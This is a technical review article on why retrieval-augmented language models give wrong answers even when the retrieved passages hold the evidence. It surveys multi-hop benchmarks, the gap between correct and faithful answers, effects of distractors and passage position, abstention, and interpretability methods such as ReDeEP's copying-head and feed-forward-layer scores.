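# Why retrieval-augmented language models fail when the evidence is available, and what interpretability shows about it

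## How retrieval-augmented models answer, and what counts as a failure despite evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents for each question and adds them to the prompt of the large language model that answers it. Without these documents, the model answers from its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever its weights stored during training. That knowledge stops at a certain date, has gaps, and comes without a source that a reader could check. RAG prevents many errors by supplying current or specialised text, but the model sometimes answers wrongly even when the passage with the answer is in the prompt.

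A retriever, which is a search program separate from the language model, scores the passages in a collection against the user's question and returns the best few. Some retrievers count shared words, while others turn the question and the passages into vectors and pick the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. A script then pastes the results into a prompt. A typical template, from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), has an instruction to answer from the passages, then four or eight passages under their titles, then the question, then the word "Answer:".

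The language model processes all this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Under greedy decoding, the program appends the most probable token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. No separate step in this loop checks the answer against the passages, so they can influence it only through the model's computation.

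In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which character the singer who performed "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line plays in the film *Country Strong*. The right answer is James Canter. The model wrote that the singer is Tim McGraw and that he appears in *Country Strong*, then gave "Tim McGraw" as its final answer.

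This is a multi-hop question because answering it takes two facts, who the singer is and whom he plays. Tim McGraw is the unnamed link between them, which *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) calls the bridge entity. The model found the bridge entity and gave it as the final answer. The question-answering system in *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) has a rule that rejects such answers, so its developers evidently expect this error.

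### Three causes of a wrong answer

A RAG system can give a wrong answer because the retriever missed the evidence, because it found relevant passages that didn't settle the question, or because the passages settled the question and the model misused them. If the retriever finds nothing about *Country Strong*, the model has only its memory to rely on. If it finds a cast list without the names of the roles, the list is relevant but insufficient. But if the list shows that Tim McGraw played James Canter and the question is about another role, answering "Tim McGraw" is the model's own mistake. Only this misuse is a failure despite evidence, and better search does not fix it.

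The line between insufficient evidence and misused evidence is harder to draw than it looks. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if the information in it makes some answer to the question plausible. The model may combine facts from the context but may not invent connections between them. For the question of where Bob was born, passages that state only that his mother was born in New York are insufficient. They become sufficient if they add that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

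The definition does not require A′ to be true, so a passage with an outdated or mistaken answer still counts as sufficient. A model that repeats that answer is marked wrong even though it used the passage correctly. Joren and colleagues found such cases among wrong answers given with sufficient context. They also found cases like *Country Strong*, where the model failed to combine the relevant information, and a substantial number where they could not determine the source of the error.

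A good retrieval score cannot replace checking what the model did with the retrieved text. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 113 configurations of a RAG system and found a correlation of −0.01 between the quality of the retrieved ranking and how closely answers stuck to the retrieved text. The figures are averages for whole systems, and a model can stick closely to bad passages, so the result leaves open how much retrieval matters for getting answers right.

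### The test sets

Three collections of multi-hop questions recur in this research. HotpotQA, by Yang and colleagues, has about 113,000 questions that paid workers wrote from Wikipedia articles. In its standard "distractor" version, each question comes with two paragraphs that hold the answer and eight distractors, which are passages that resemble the question but do not help answer it. 2WikiMultihopQA, introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), uses templates and logical rules to generate questions from Wikipedia text and the Wikidata database. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that it has 192,606 questions with ten paragraphs each. *MuSiQue*, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), chains single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 paragraphs.

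MuSiQue is deliberately the hardest of the three. Trivedi and colleagues had noticed that models could often skip a hop. For example, if only one person in the paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, a model can name the novel without working out which author the question means. They therefore trained models to answer the later sub-question with the answer to the earlier one blanked out, and discarded the pairs where the models succeeded. They also drew the distractors from paragraphs that answer other sub-questions, which makes them hard to tell from the real evidence.

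All three sets supply the supporting paragraphs, but these may not always contain enough evidence to answer the question. Joren and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label whether samples of questions had sufficient context, and it labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of their MuSiQue questions. They had cut the context at 6,000 tokens, but extending it to 10,000 changed almost nothing. The model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test items, but those items came from other benchmarks, so it may be too strict with long chains of reasoning. Even if it is, studies usually assume the evidence was in the prompt because of how the data was built, and few check this question by question.

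For their main comparison of right and wrong answers, Guo and colleagues retrieved a fixed amount of text per question and set no condition on what it contained, so some of the wrong answers may be retrieval failures. Their second experiment is more relevant here because it deliberately mixes supporting and distracting passages for 667 MuSiQue questions, a set they call Mix-MuSiQue. Their appendix presents the James Canter question as an example from this set, but it prints the question and the outputs without the passages, so readers cannot check whether the passages named the role.

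*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collects nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, which answered everyday questions, summarised news and described businesses. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. Two annotators labelled each response independently and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained such a stretch, but only 78.8% of the time on which words to mark. *LUMINA* (2025) describes a later extension of the test set with responses from Llama 3 8B.

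### Correct answers and faithful answers

RAGTruth and the multi-hop sets do not measure the same thing. An answer is correct if it matches the true answer, and faithful if the supplied documents support it. Take the question "What is the capital of Canada?", with a different passage in the prompt each time:

| Passage in the prompt | Answer | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ottawa is the capital of Canada." | Ottawa | Yes | Yes |
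| "Ottawa lies on a river." | Ottawa | Yes | No |
| "Toronto is the capital of Canada." | Toronto | No | Yes |
| "Ottawa is the capital of Canada." | Toronto | No | No |

An answer can mix claims that the retrieved passage supports with claims that it doesn't. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, GPT-3.5 was asked where the band One Direction comes from. It answered "London, England", which the passage supported, and added Mullingar, which is true but not in the passage. Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, failed more clearly when asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils. The passage explained that pencils never contained lead, but the model answered "1835", which is neither correct nor faithful to the passage.

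The oldest method of grading answers, exact match, requires the same words as the reference answer, so it rejects a full sentence that contains "London, England" because of the extra words. In the same evaluation, people graded 1,200 answers, all from cases where the retriever had found the right passage. Exact match accepted only 22% of the answers that people judged correct. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge (a second language model that labels answers as right or wrong), accepted 89% of them, but it also accepted 13% of the answers that people judged wrong. Guo and colleagues use an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so their labels probably contain some errors.

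The choice of label can change the diagnosis. If a model ignores the passages and gives a true answer from memory, a study that labels correctness counts the answer as a success. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues count a true statement as a hallucination if the documents do not support it, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when no document mentions payment. (They tag these cases separately, so users of the data can exclude them.) A collection of unfaithful answers will therefore contain many in which the model drew on memory, almost by definition. A collection of incorrect answers excludes true answers from memory but includes wrong answers copied from a misleading passage.

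The two best-known internal diagnoses differ in this way. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth and concluded that the model adds too much parametric knowledge and fails to retain information from the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B with correctness labels and concluded that wrong answers rely too heavily on the retrieved text. Both can be right about their own data. The labels probably don't fully explain the disagreement, since the tasks and models also differ, but any comparison of the two findings has to account for the labels first. Guo and colleagues make this harder by calling their correct answers "faithful" when they discuss error detection, although their judge graded correctness.

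The two labels can differ widely for the same response, as they do for the one that answers "Tim McGraw." That answer is wrong, and no passage supports the claim that McGraw plays a character called Tim McGraw. But the two sentences before it are probably well supported, so an annotator looking for unsupported statements might find little to mark.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use a stricter definition, calling a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Readers can't tell from the answer whether the model used the passage, because the text looks the same either way. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were of this after-the-fact kind.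 Below, "faithful" keeps its weaker meaning of "supported by the documents", whether or not the documents influenced the answer.

### What happens inside the model

To settle it, researchers have to look at the computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. For each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector. They add to it, in two steps. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

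$$x^{\text{mid},\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}^{\ell}, \qquad x^{\ell} = x^{\text{mid},\ell} + \text{FFN}^{\ell}.$$

Many attention heads carry out the attention step; Llama 2 7B has 1,024 in total. Each head assigns weights to the available token positions and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current position. Information can move between tokens only in this way, so a retrieved fact has to pass through attention to reach the answer. The feed-forward layer (FFN) then processes each position separately. Sun and colleagues, following earlier work, treat the FFNs as the main store of parametric knowledge, where certain patterns in the incoming vector trigger the addition of associated content. Much of the research builds on this picture, in which heads bring in information from the passages and FFNs bring in parametric knowledge, but it is a simplification because FFNs also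 process what the heads have just delivered.

The causal mask restricts attention heads so that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The order of the prompt therefore matters. If the passages come before the question, as in the template above, the model processes them without access to the question and can pick out what is relevant only at the question's tokens or later. If the question comes first, as Sun and colleagues assume in their notation, the passage tokens can draw on the question, but the question tokens contain nothing from the passages. Output tokens can also draw on earlier output. Llama 3 had already written "Tim McGraw" before it had to produce a final answer about *Country Strong*, so its heads could copy the name from its own output.

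At the last layer the model turns the residual stream into a prediction. It normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary; a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation early, to the vector at some intermediate layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U.$$

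After softmax, the result is a distribution over words, roughly what the model would predict if the computation stopped at that layer. Sun and colleagues compare readings from just before and just after an FFN to measure how much parametric knowledge the FFN added. In the *Country Strong* case, the lens could show at which layer "Tim" became more probable than "James". Readings from early layers are less reliable, since the vector there may hold information in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up. The lens also does not show whether the preference for "Tim" came from a passage, the question or the model's own earlier words. To trace the source, Guo and colleagues use an attribution graph, a weighted map of how tokens and internal features contributed to one output.

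## Conditions under which models misuse the evidence they are given

Researchers can learn a lot about these failures without looking inside the model, by changing one thing in the prompt, such as the order of the passages, and comparing the answers. Many of these tests use open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are cheap to run but weaker than the large commercial models, so the measured error rates may not apply to the best systems.

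### How often models fail with sufficient context

An error rate is hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the passages were sufficient to answer the questions. Joren and colleagues tested several models on 115 hand-labelled questions, a deliberately difficult set. The context was sufficient for 63 of them (54.8%). The table shows how four models from 2024 did on those 63, and its last column shows how often they answered wrongly on the other 52.

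| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 34.6% |

With sufficient context, Claude and Gemini gave nearly the same share of right answers, but on the rest Claude mostly abstained and Gemini mostly answered wrongly. A low rate of wrong answers can come from caution as well as from good use of the evidence. The samples are very small, and Claude's 3.2% rate of wrong answers represents only two answers. The gap between large and small models was much wider on MuSiQue. Among questions whose context an automatic labeller judged sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 83.4% right and Gemma 2 27B got 23.3%.

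*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tested commercial RAG products, gives the closest figure for how often current systems fail despite having the evidence. About 2% of each system's answers were wrong even though the system had returned sources. This is closer to an upper bound than to the actual rate, because a returned source may not contain the answer. In a pilot run, the researchers checked the text one product had retrieved and found the right answer in a third of its failures, some of which were refusals to answer. They call that product "the vendor system", so the study may not be independent.

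The 2% figure probably understates the problem for multi-hop questions. In *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), GPT-5.2 answered 69% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly when given five passages for each. A simple keyword search picked the passages, so some of the errors were probably due to missing evidence. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for the strongest models of late 2026 that is based on checking, for each question, whether the context contained the needed evidence.

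### Distractors and position

A retriever that returns ten passages usually returns several distractors along with the relevant one. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) scored passages by how strongly they distract models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the most distracting ones can affect the answer even when a relevant document is also in the prompt. *MUDDLE* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that the harm from an irrelevant passage depends on how it relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents even help.

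*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) separates the effect of resemblance from the effect of length. Each prompt contains one supporting passage and is filled to a fixed length with distractors. Some are random Wikipedia passages. The "hard" ones come from a keyword search on the question, and GPT-4o-mini screens out any that contain the answer in some form. The paper raises the share of hard distractors without changing the length. It reports that accuracy does not fall linearly, and examines how much of the loss comes with the first 10% of hard distractors. If that first portion accounts for most of the loss, as the title suggests, a filter that removes half of the distractors will help very little.

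*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), the best-known study of position, found that language models answer less accurately when the relevant text is in the middle of a long prompt than when it is near either end. *Lost at the End* (2026) found a different pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads both images and text. The model received ten retrieved passages for each of 496 questions about pictures, and only the position of the supporting passage changed. It answered 45.2% of the questions correctly when that passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. Across six combinations of model and test set, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher when the supporting passage came first than when it came last.

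The errors in that study also show that position and distraction are closely linked. As the supporting passage moved back, the rate of answers that came from a distractor rose from 20.8% to 37.6% and then 41.8% in one set of runs, and the retriever had typically ranked that distractor first or second. Moving the evidence to the end also moves the distractors ahead of it, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Distractors don't explain all the errors, because accuracy was only 50% to 72% even when the supporting passage was the only one in the prompt. The study tested small models working with images, so it doesn't show whether the strongest text models of 2026 still have a position effect of any size.

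### Conflict with parametric knowledge

When a retrieved passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, the passage may be wrong, and the model would have answered correctly without it. Or the passage may be correct, and the model still gives a wrong answer it learned in training. Only the second case is a failure to use correct evidence, but researchers find it easier to plant a false passage than to find a wrong answer the model has learned.

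In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three open models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading context. To create the misleading context, Setiawan edited a supporting passage so that it backed a wrong answer, then placed it among other retrieved passages. The models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing. When it was misleading, they still answered 41.6% of the questions, despite being told to abstain when in doubt about the context. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name, which is about a quarter of all questions asked with misleading context. Asking the models to reason step by step helped little.

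A false passage can contain enough information to answer a question, so an instruction to abstain when the context is insufficient does not require the model to reject it. The experiment therefore measures how readily small models follow a passage, not how often they repeat a wrong answer from memory when given a correct passage. To measure the second, a researcher would have to ask the model each question without passages, select those it always gets wrong with the same answer, and then supply a correct passage for each.

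Average accuracy gives some idea of whether a model's memory or the retrieved passages usually determine its answer. Jain and Vedam found that Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly from memory and 58% with five passages, so the passages supplied or corrected many answers. These averages do not show how many answers the passages changed from right to wrong, or how many wrong answers from memory remained. The next section describes how the two sources compete inside the model.

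Retrieved passages can also contradict each other. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction in every such task and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source without comparing it with the others.

### Combining several passages

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, studied how an agent, a system in which a language model chooses its own searches and runs several before answering, handles multi-hop questions. One of their examples is "Who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper The North Star?" The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches to look into Nell's marriage.

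On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, an agent built on GPT-4o-mini gave 551 wrong answers. In 69% of these, the agent had failed to retrieve at least one required passage. Only 9% were reasoning errors, made even though the agent had retrieved all the required passages. These errors became more common when Wei and colleagues improved the search by giving the agent a running list of unanswered sub-questions, without changing the retriever or the document collection. Wrong answers with missing evidence fell from 382 to 234, but the total fell only from 551 to 533. Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of the wrong answers, and abstentions from 7% to 13%.

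Part of this rise comes from a change in how errors are classified. The new system records when the model declares a sub-question solved, so the researchers can count a premature declaration as a reasoning error. In the original agent, the same mistake would usually count as missing evidence. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 50.2% for the new system, which is inconsistent with 533 wrong answers out of 1,000.) Even so, the total number of wrong answers hardly changed. An agent with better evidence still has to judge when that evidence is complete, and this agent often misjudged it.

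### Answering when the model should abstain

A model should abstain when neither the context nor its training gives it the answer. The last column of the table above shows that models often don't. Retrieving a passage on the right topic seems to make them more likely to answer. In the tests by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed. Some of this drop is intended, since the passages answer some of the questions, but the models also gave wrong answers where they would otherwise have abstained.

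Setiawan's small models abstained reliably when the evidence was missing, which seems to contradict this. The difference probably lies in how close the passages come to an answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) examines passages that name the right people and events but lack the one fact needed to answer the question. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions with such passages, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions whose evidence was sufficient. The paper also tried to detect gaps in the evidence from the generated answers. On questions about invented news, which no model could have memorised, four such methods ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence only 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance.

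A rule that blocks answers whenever the context is insufficient would block many correct ones. Joren and colleagues found that the large models they tested correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, thanks to memory, partial evidence or a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question. They therefore combined a label for whether the context was sufficient with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and let the model abstain when the combined score was low. The share of correct answers among the questions the models still answered rose by 2% to 10%.

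Training a model to abstain was harder. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 MuSiQue questions and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. After the training, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of test questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version they trained without any "I don't know" examples never abstained, so the training itself had taught the model to answer, and the 400 examples offset only a little of that effect.

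Whether a commercial product answers without evidence depends heavily on how its vendor balances answering against declining. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* includes 54 trials per system in which the documents lacked the answer. Gemini answered in 53, OpenAI's product in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. A cautious system can also decline when it has usable evidence, which may have happened in the 11% of CustomGPT.ai's abstentions that came with citations. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents only partly cover, where the model should answer some parts and abstain on others instead of making a single decision to answer or decline.

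### Removing the evidence

All these experiments compare large groups of prompts. To find out what a particular passage did for a particular answer, a researcher can delete it and run the model again. With two supporting passages, A and B, it takes three further runs, and the pattern of right and wrong answers shows how the answer depended on them:

| What the answer depends on | Without A | Without B | Without both |
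|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Only A | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Either passage | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Neither passage | Right | Right | Right |

Jain and Vedam changed one passage at a time for 200 HotpotQA questions, usually a supporting passage that the model had cited. Deleting the passage lowered Qwen-3 8B's accuracy from 58.5% to 28.5%. Replacing it with a related passage that did not support the answer lowered accuracy to 27%, so the replacement did little harm beyond the loss of the evidence. Adding a second copy of the passage had no effect on average. For GPT-5.2, deletion lowered accuracy from 69% to 48%.

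Jain and Vedam then took 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages, and deleted each passage alone and then both. They scored the answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's words match those of the reference answer. Deleting one passage lowered Qwen-3 8B's score by 0.205 on average, and deleting the other lowered it by 0.186. Deleting both lowered it by 0.493, more than the two separate drops combined. They conclude that the passages interact, and that tests that delete one passage at a time can understate how much the model depends on its evidence.

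The averages make the interaction look stronger than it is. If a question needs both passages, deleting either one is enough to ruin the answer, and deleting the other as well adds nothing. When the deletions are compared within each question, removing both passages lowered the score by an average of only 0.046 more than the worse of the two single deletions. For most questions, then, the answer depended almost entirely on one passage, which was sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Deleting the less important passage must even have raised the score slightly on average, because the larger of the two single drops averaged about 0.447 (0.493 minus 0.046), while the two drops together add up to only 0.391.

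For seven of the 51 questions, the model still answered correctly when either passage was deleted but answered wrongly when both were. Jain and Vedam call these passages complementary, but they fit the third row of the table better because either one was enough. In their example, the model had to name a series of books and could do so from the article on *Animorphs* or the one on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. This fits Trivedi and colleagues' observation that models can often skip a hop, and it means that a model may not have taken two steps to answer a question labeled "multi-hop".

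Deleting text also shortens the prompt and moves the remaining passages, and either change could alter the answer. Jain and Vedam therefore describe their results as sensitivity to a change in the prompt, not as proof of what caused the original answer.

For more than two passages the number of combinations grows quickly, since $n$ passages have $2^n$ subsets. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, summarise them with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a passage over all the combinations it could join. With two passages, the value of A is

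$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A,B) - v(B)],$$

where $v$ measures how strongly the model favours its original answer given only the passages in brackets. For larger sets, the researchers estimate the value from a sample of subsets. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that these models use documents in a nearly all-or-nothing way, with high values for relevant documents and values near zero for the rest. In some set-ups, more than 70% of questions had a mismatch: the model ignored the retriever's top document or relied mainly on a lower-ranked one. That need not be the model's fault, since the retriever may have ranked the documents badly.

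A single value per passage also loses information. If $v$ is 1 when the model favours its answer and 0 otherwise, A and B each get ½ whether the answer needs both passages or either one is enough. The results of the separate deletions distinguish these two cases.

### Finding the fault in an agent's run

In an agent, a bad search result can lead to a bad follow-up question, and the error may become visible only several steps later. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) inject faults so that they know where each failure began. They pause the agent at a chosen hop, empty the search results or swap in irrelevant, false or outdated material, and let the agent continue. They sort failures into retrieval failures, tool failures such as ending the search too early, and answer failures. But the main results concern the hop where the fault entered, so they don't show how well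 anyone can tell a retrieval failure from an answer failure.

An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered three-hop MuSiQue questions correctly after 82% to 84% of faults, leaving 100 wrong answers to diagnose. An LLM judge given the full record of the run and the correct answer identified the faulty hop in 26% of cases when the fault was at the first hop, 25% at the second and 43% at the third. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Repairing the search at one hop and checking whether the answer recovered identified 51% of first-hop faults and 25% of second-hop faults. Another method identified 91% of first-hop faults but none at the other hops, because it almost always selected the first hop.

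In one run, the agent had to name the president of the new country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Indonesia. At the second hop, the researchers replaced "East Timor" in the evidence with "Chris Harrison". The agent kept searching, then replied that the documents did not give the president's name. The judge traced the failure to the third hop, and two other methods traced it to the first. Only the repair method that left the other hops untouched correctly traced it to the second.

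Changing a single fact in this way harmed agents less than Setiawan's edited passages harmed his models. When Pothuru and colleagues altered a fact at the first hop, agents built on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered 71% of the questions correctly, and only 10% of their answers contained the altered fact. These agents could search again and find the original text, while Setiawan's models had only the prompt. The two studies also used different models, so the comparison is rough.

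Even a perfect diagnosis of this kind would describe only the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose two models are given a cast list that names Tim McGraw's role in *Country Strong*, and both wrongly answer "Tim McGraw" when asked for the role. One may never have picked up the role's name from the list. The other may have picked it up but then copied the singer's name from its own previous sentence. Deleting the cast list would not change either answer, although the two models need different repairs.

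## How retrieved text and stored knowledge combine inside the model

The usual explanation for unsupported statements in RAG comes from *ReDeEP*, by Sun and colleagues. In their account, certain attention heads copy information from the passages, but the model retains too little of it, and the feed-forward layers near the end of the model add too much stored knowledge. Later experiments broadly support these separate roles for attention heads and feed-forward layers, but they also found exceptions. Some attention heads recall stored facts, and one model needs a particular feed-forward layer to answer from the context.

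### Copying heads and knowledge FFNs

Before an attention head adds its weighted mix to the current position, it transforms the vectors in that mix. Head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\text{Attn}_i^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}.$$

The attention weights $a_{i,j}$ determine how much the head takes from each token, and the matrix $W_{OV}$, which is fixed after training, determines what it passes on. In a copying head, $W_{OV}$ tends to raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. If such a head attends to "James" in the cast list, "James" becomes more probable as the next word.

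Researchers can identify copying heads from the weights alone. They multiply $W_{OV}$ by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, then count the positive eigenvalues of the result. Each positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. These matrices are very large, so Sun and colleagues estimated the count from simpler properties, mainly the sum of the diagonal entries.

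*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) examines induction heads, an earlier example of copying from the prompt. These heads complete repeated patterns with the help of a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "McGraw" holds the information that "Tim" preceded it. When "Tim" appears again, the induction head finds that position and raises the probability of "McGraw", whether or not Tim McGraw is the right answer.

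Feed-forward layers can be written as a kind of lookup table:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Each key $k_i$ is a pattern, and the layer adds more of the value $v_i$ when the incoming vector $x$ matches that pattern more closely. One key might respond to "capital" together with "Canada", with a value that raises the logit of "Ottawa". The keys and values are learned in training, but $x$ also carries information from the attention heads, so the retrieved text affects which values the layer adds.

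Sun and colleagues use the name "knowledge FFNs" for the later feed-forward layers whose activity correlates most strongly with unsupported statements. The name is based on that correlation, not on a test of what those particular layers store.

### How ReDeEP measures the two sources

The external context score compares what the model is writing with the passage text that a head attends to. For the token at position $n$, Sun and colleagues take the 10% of context tokens that get the most attention from head $h$, a set they call $\mathcal{I}_n^{\ell,h}$. They average the last-layer vectors of these tokens and compute the cosine similarity with the last-layer vector at position $n$:

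$$\mathcal{E}_n^{\ell,h} = \frac{e \cdot x_n^L}{\lVert e \rVert\, \lVert x_n^L \rVert}, \qquad e = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_n^{\ell,h}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_n^{\ell,h}} x_j^L.$$

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's provisional prediction. Sun and colleagues apply the logit lens and softmax just before and just after the layer, which gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

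$$\mathcal{P}_n^{\ell} = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\text{mid},\ell}) \,\|\, q(x_n^{\ell})\big), \qquad q(x) = \text{softmax}(\text{LogitLens}(x)).$$

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, the divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \ln\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \ln\frac{Q_t}{M_t}.$$

Suppose a feed-forward layer reverses the model's preference between two names, with these invented probabilities:

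| | "James" | "Tim" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer ($P$) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the layer ($Q$) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average ($M$) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The sum for $P$ is $0.60 \ln(0.60/0.45) + 0.30 \ln(0.30/0.45) + 0 \approx 0.173 - 0.122 = 0.051$. The sum for $Q$ is the same because the two names' probabilities are swapped, so the score is 0.051. The highest possible score is $\ln 2$, about 0.693. If the layer had moved only 0.02 of the probability from "James" to "Tim", the score would have been about 0.0002.

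A layer that corrected the prediction from "Tim" to "James" would also score 0.051. The score therefore measures how much the layer changed the prediction, but not whether the change came from stored knowledge or made the answer worse. A layer that strengthens a name the heads copied from a passage can score as high as one that replaces it with a name from memory.

The external context score has a similar problem. The head only selects which context tokens enter the comparison, which uses vectors from the end of the model. A high score means that the response resembles the text the head attended to, but this can happen even if the head had no influence on the response. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both scores are proxies and may be inexact. *LUMINA* goes further, objecting that they linked the scores to unsupported statements without showing that the scores measure the model's use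 of retrieved text or stored knowledge.

### What ReDeEP found

Sun and colleagues computed both scores for Llama 2 7B on the training set of RAGTruth. In responses with unsupported statements, the average external context score was lower for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads than in responses without them, and the later feed-forward layers had higher parametric knowledge scores. Heads with a large gap in external context score between the two groups of responses also tended to be copying heads. The correlation was 0.41, so the tendency to copy accounts for about 17% of the variation in the gap.

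Finding the gap in 1,006 heads weakens the case for copying heads in particular. If nearly every head shows the gap, including heads that do not copy, it probably reflects a difference between the responses. A response with invented details will usually resemble the passages less, whichever passage tokens a head selects for the comparison.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurements on Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model, with questions about company financial reports. Every head had a higher external context score in supported responses, and the later feed-forward layers again changed the prediction more in unsupported ones. But they found no correlation with copying heads. They used an estimate of copying that takes less computation and labels from automatic detectors, so the two models may differ less than these results suggest. Still, the link to copying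 heads is the least well-supported part of the account.

The knowledge FFNs are also hard to locate. When Sun and colleagues built error detectors from the scores for Llama 3 8B, they tuned the number of feed-forward layers separately for each test set and version of the method. The tuned number ranged from one to 30 of the model's 32 layers, and a set of 30 can hardly be a specialised group near the end of the model.

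Sun and colleagues also examined supported responses to questions that Llama 2 could answer correctly without documents, as judged by GPT-4o. Parametric knowledge scores were lower for these responses than for unsupported ones. They see this as support for their account, since the model makes less harmful use of its stored knowledge when that knowledge is correct. The result also fits a simpler reading of the score. When stored knowledge and the passage agree, a feed-forward layer has little to change, so its score stays low even if stored knowledge contributed to the answer.

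### The causal test

Sun and colleagues tested whether these components affect the output by intervening on them. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, so that the heads mixed in text from arbitrary positions. Separately, they multiplied the output of five knowledge FFNs by ten. As controls, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers and to feed-forward layers next to the chosen ones. They measured the change in the negative log-likelihood of truthful responses, which rises when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Intervening on the copying heads or knowledge FFNs had a significantly larger effect than intervening on the controls.

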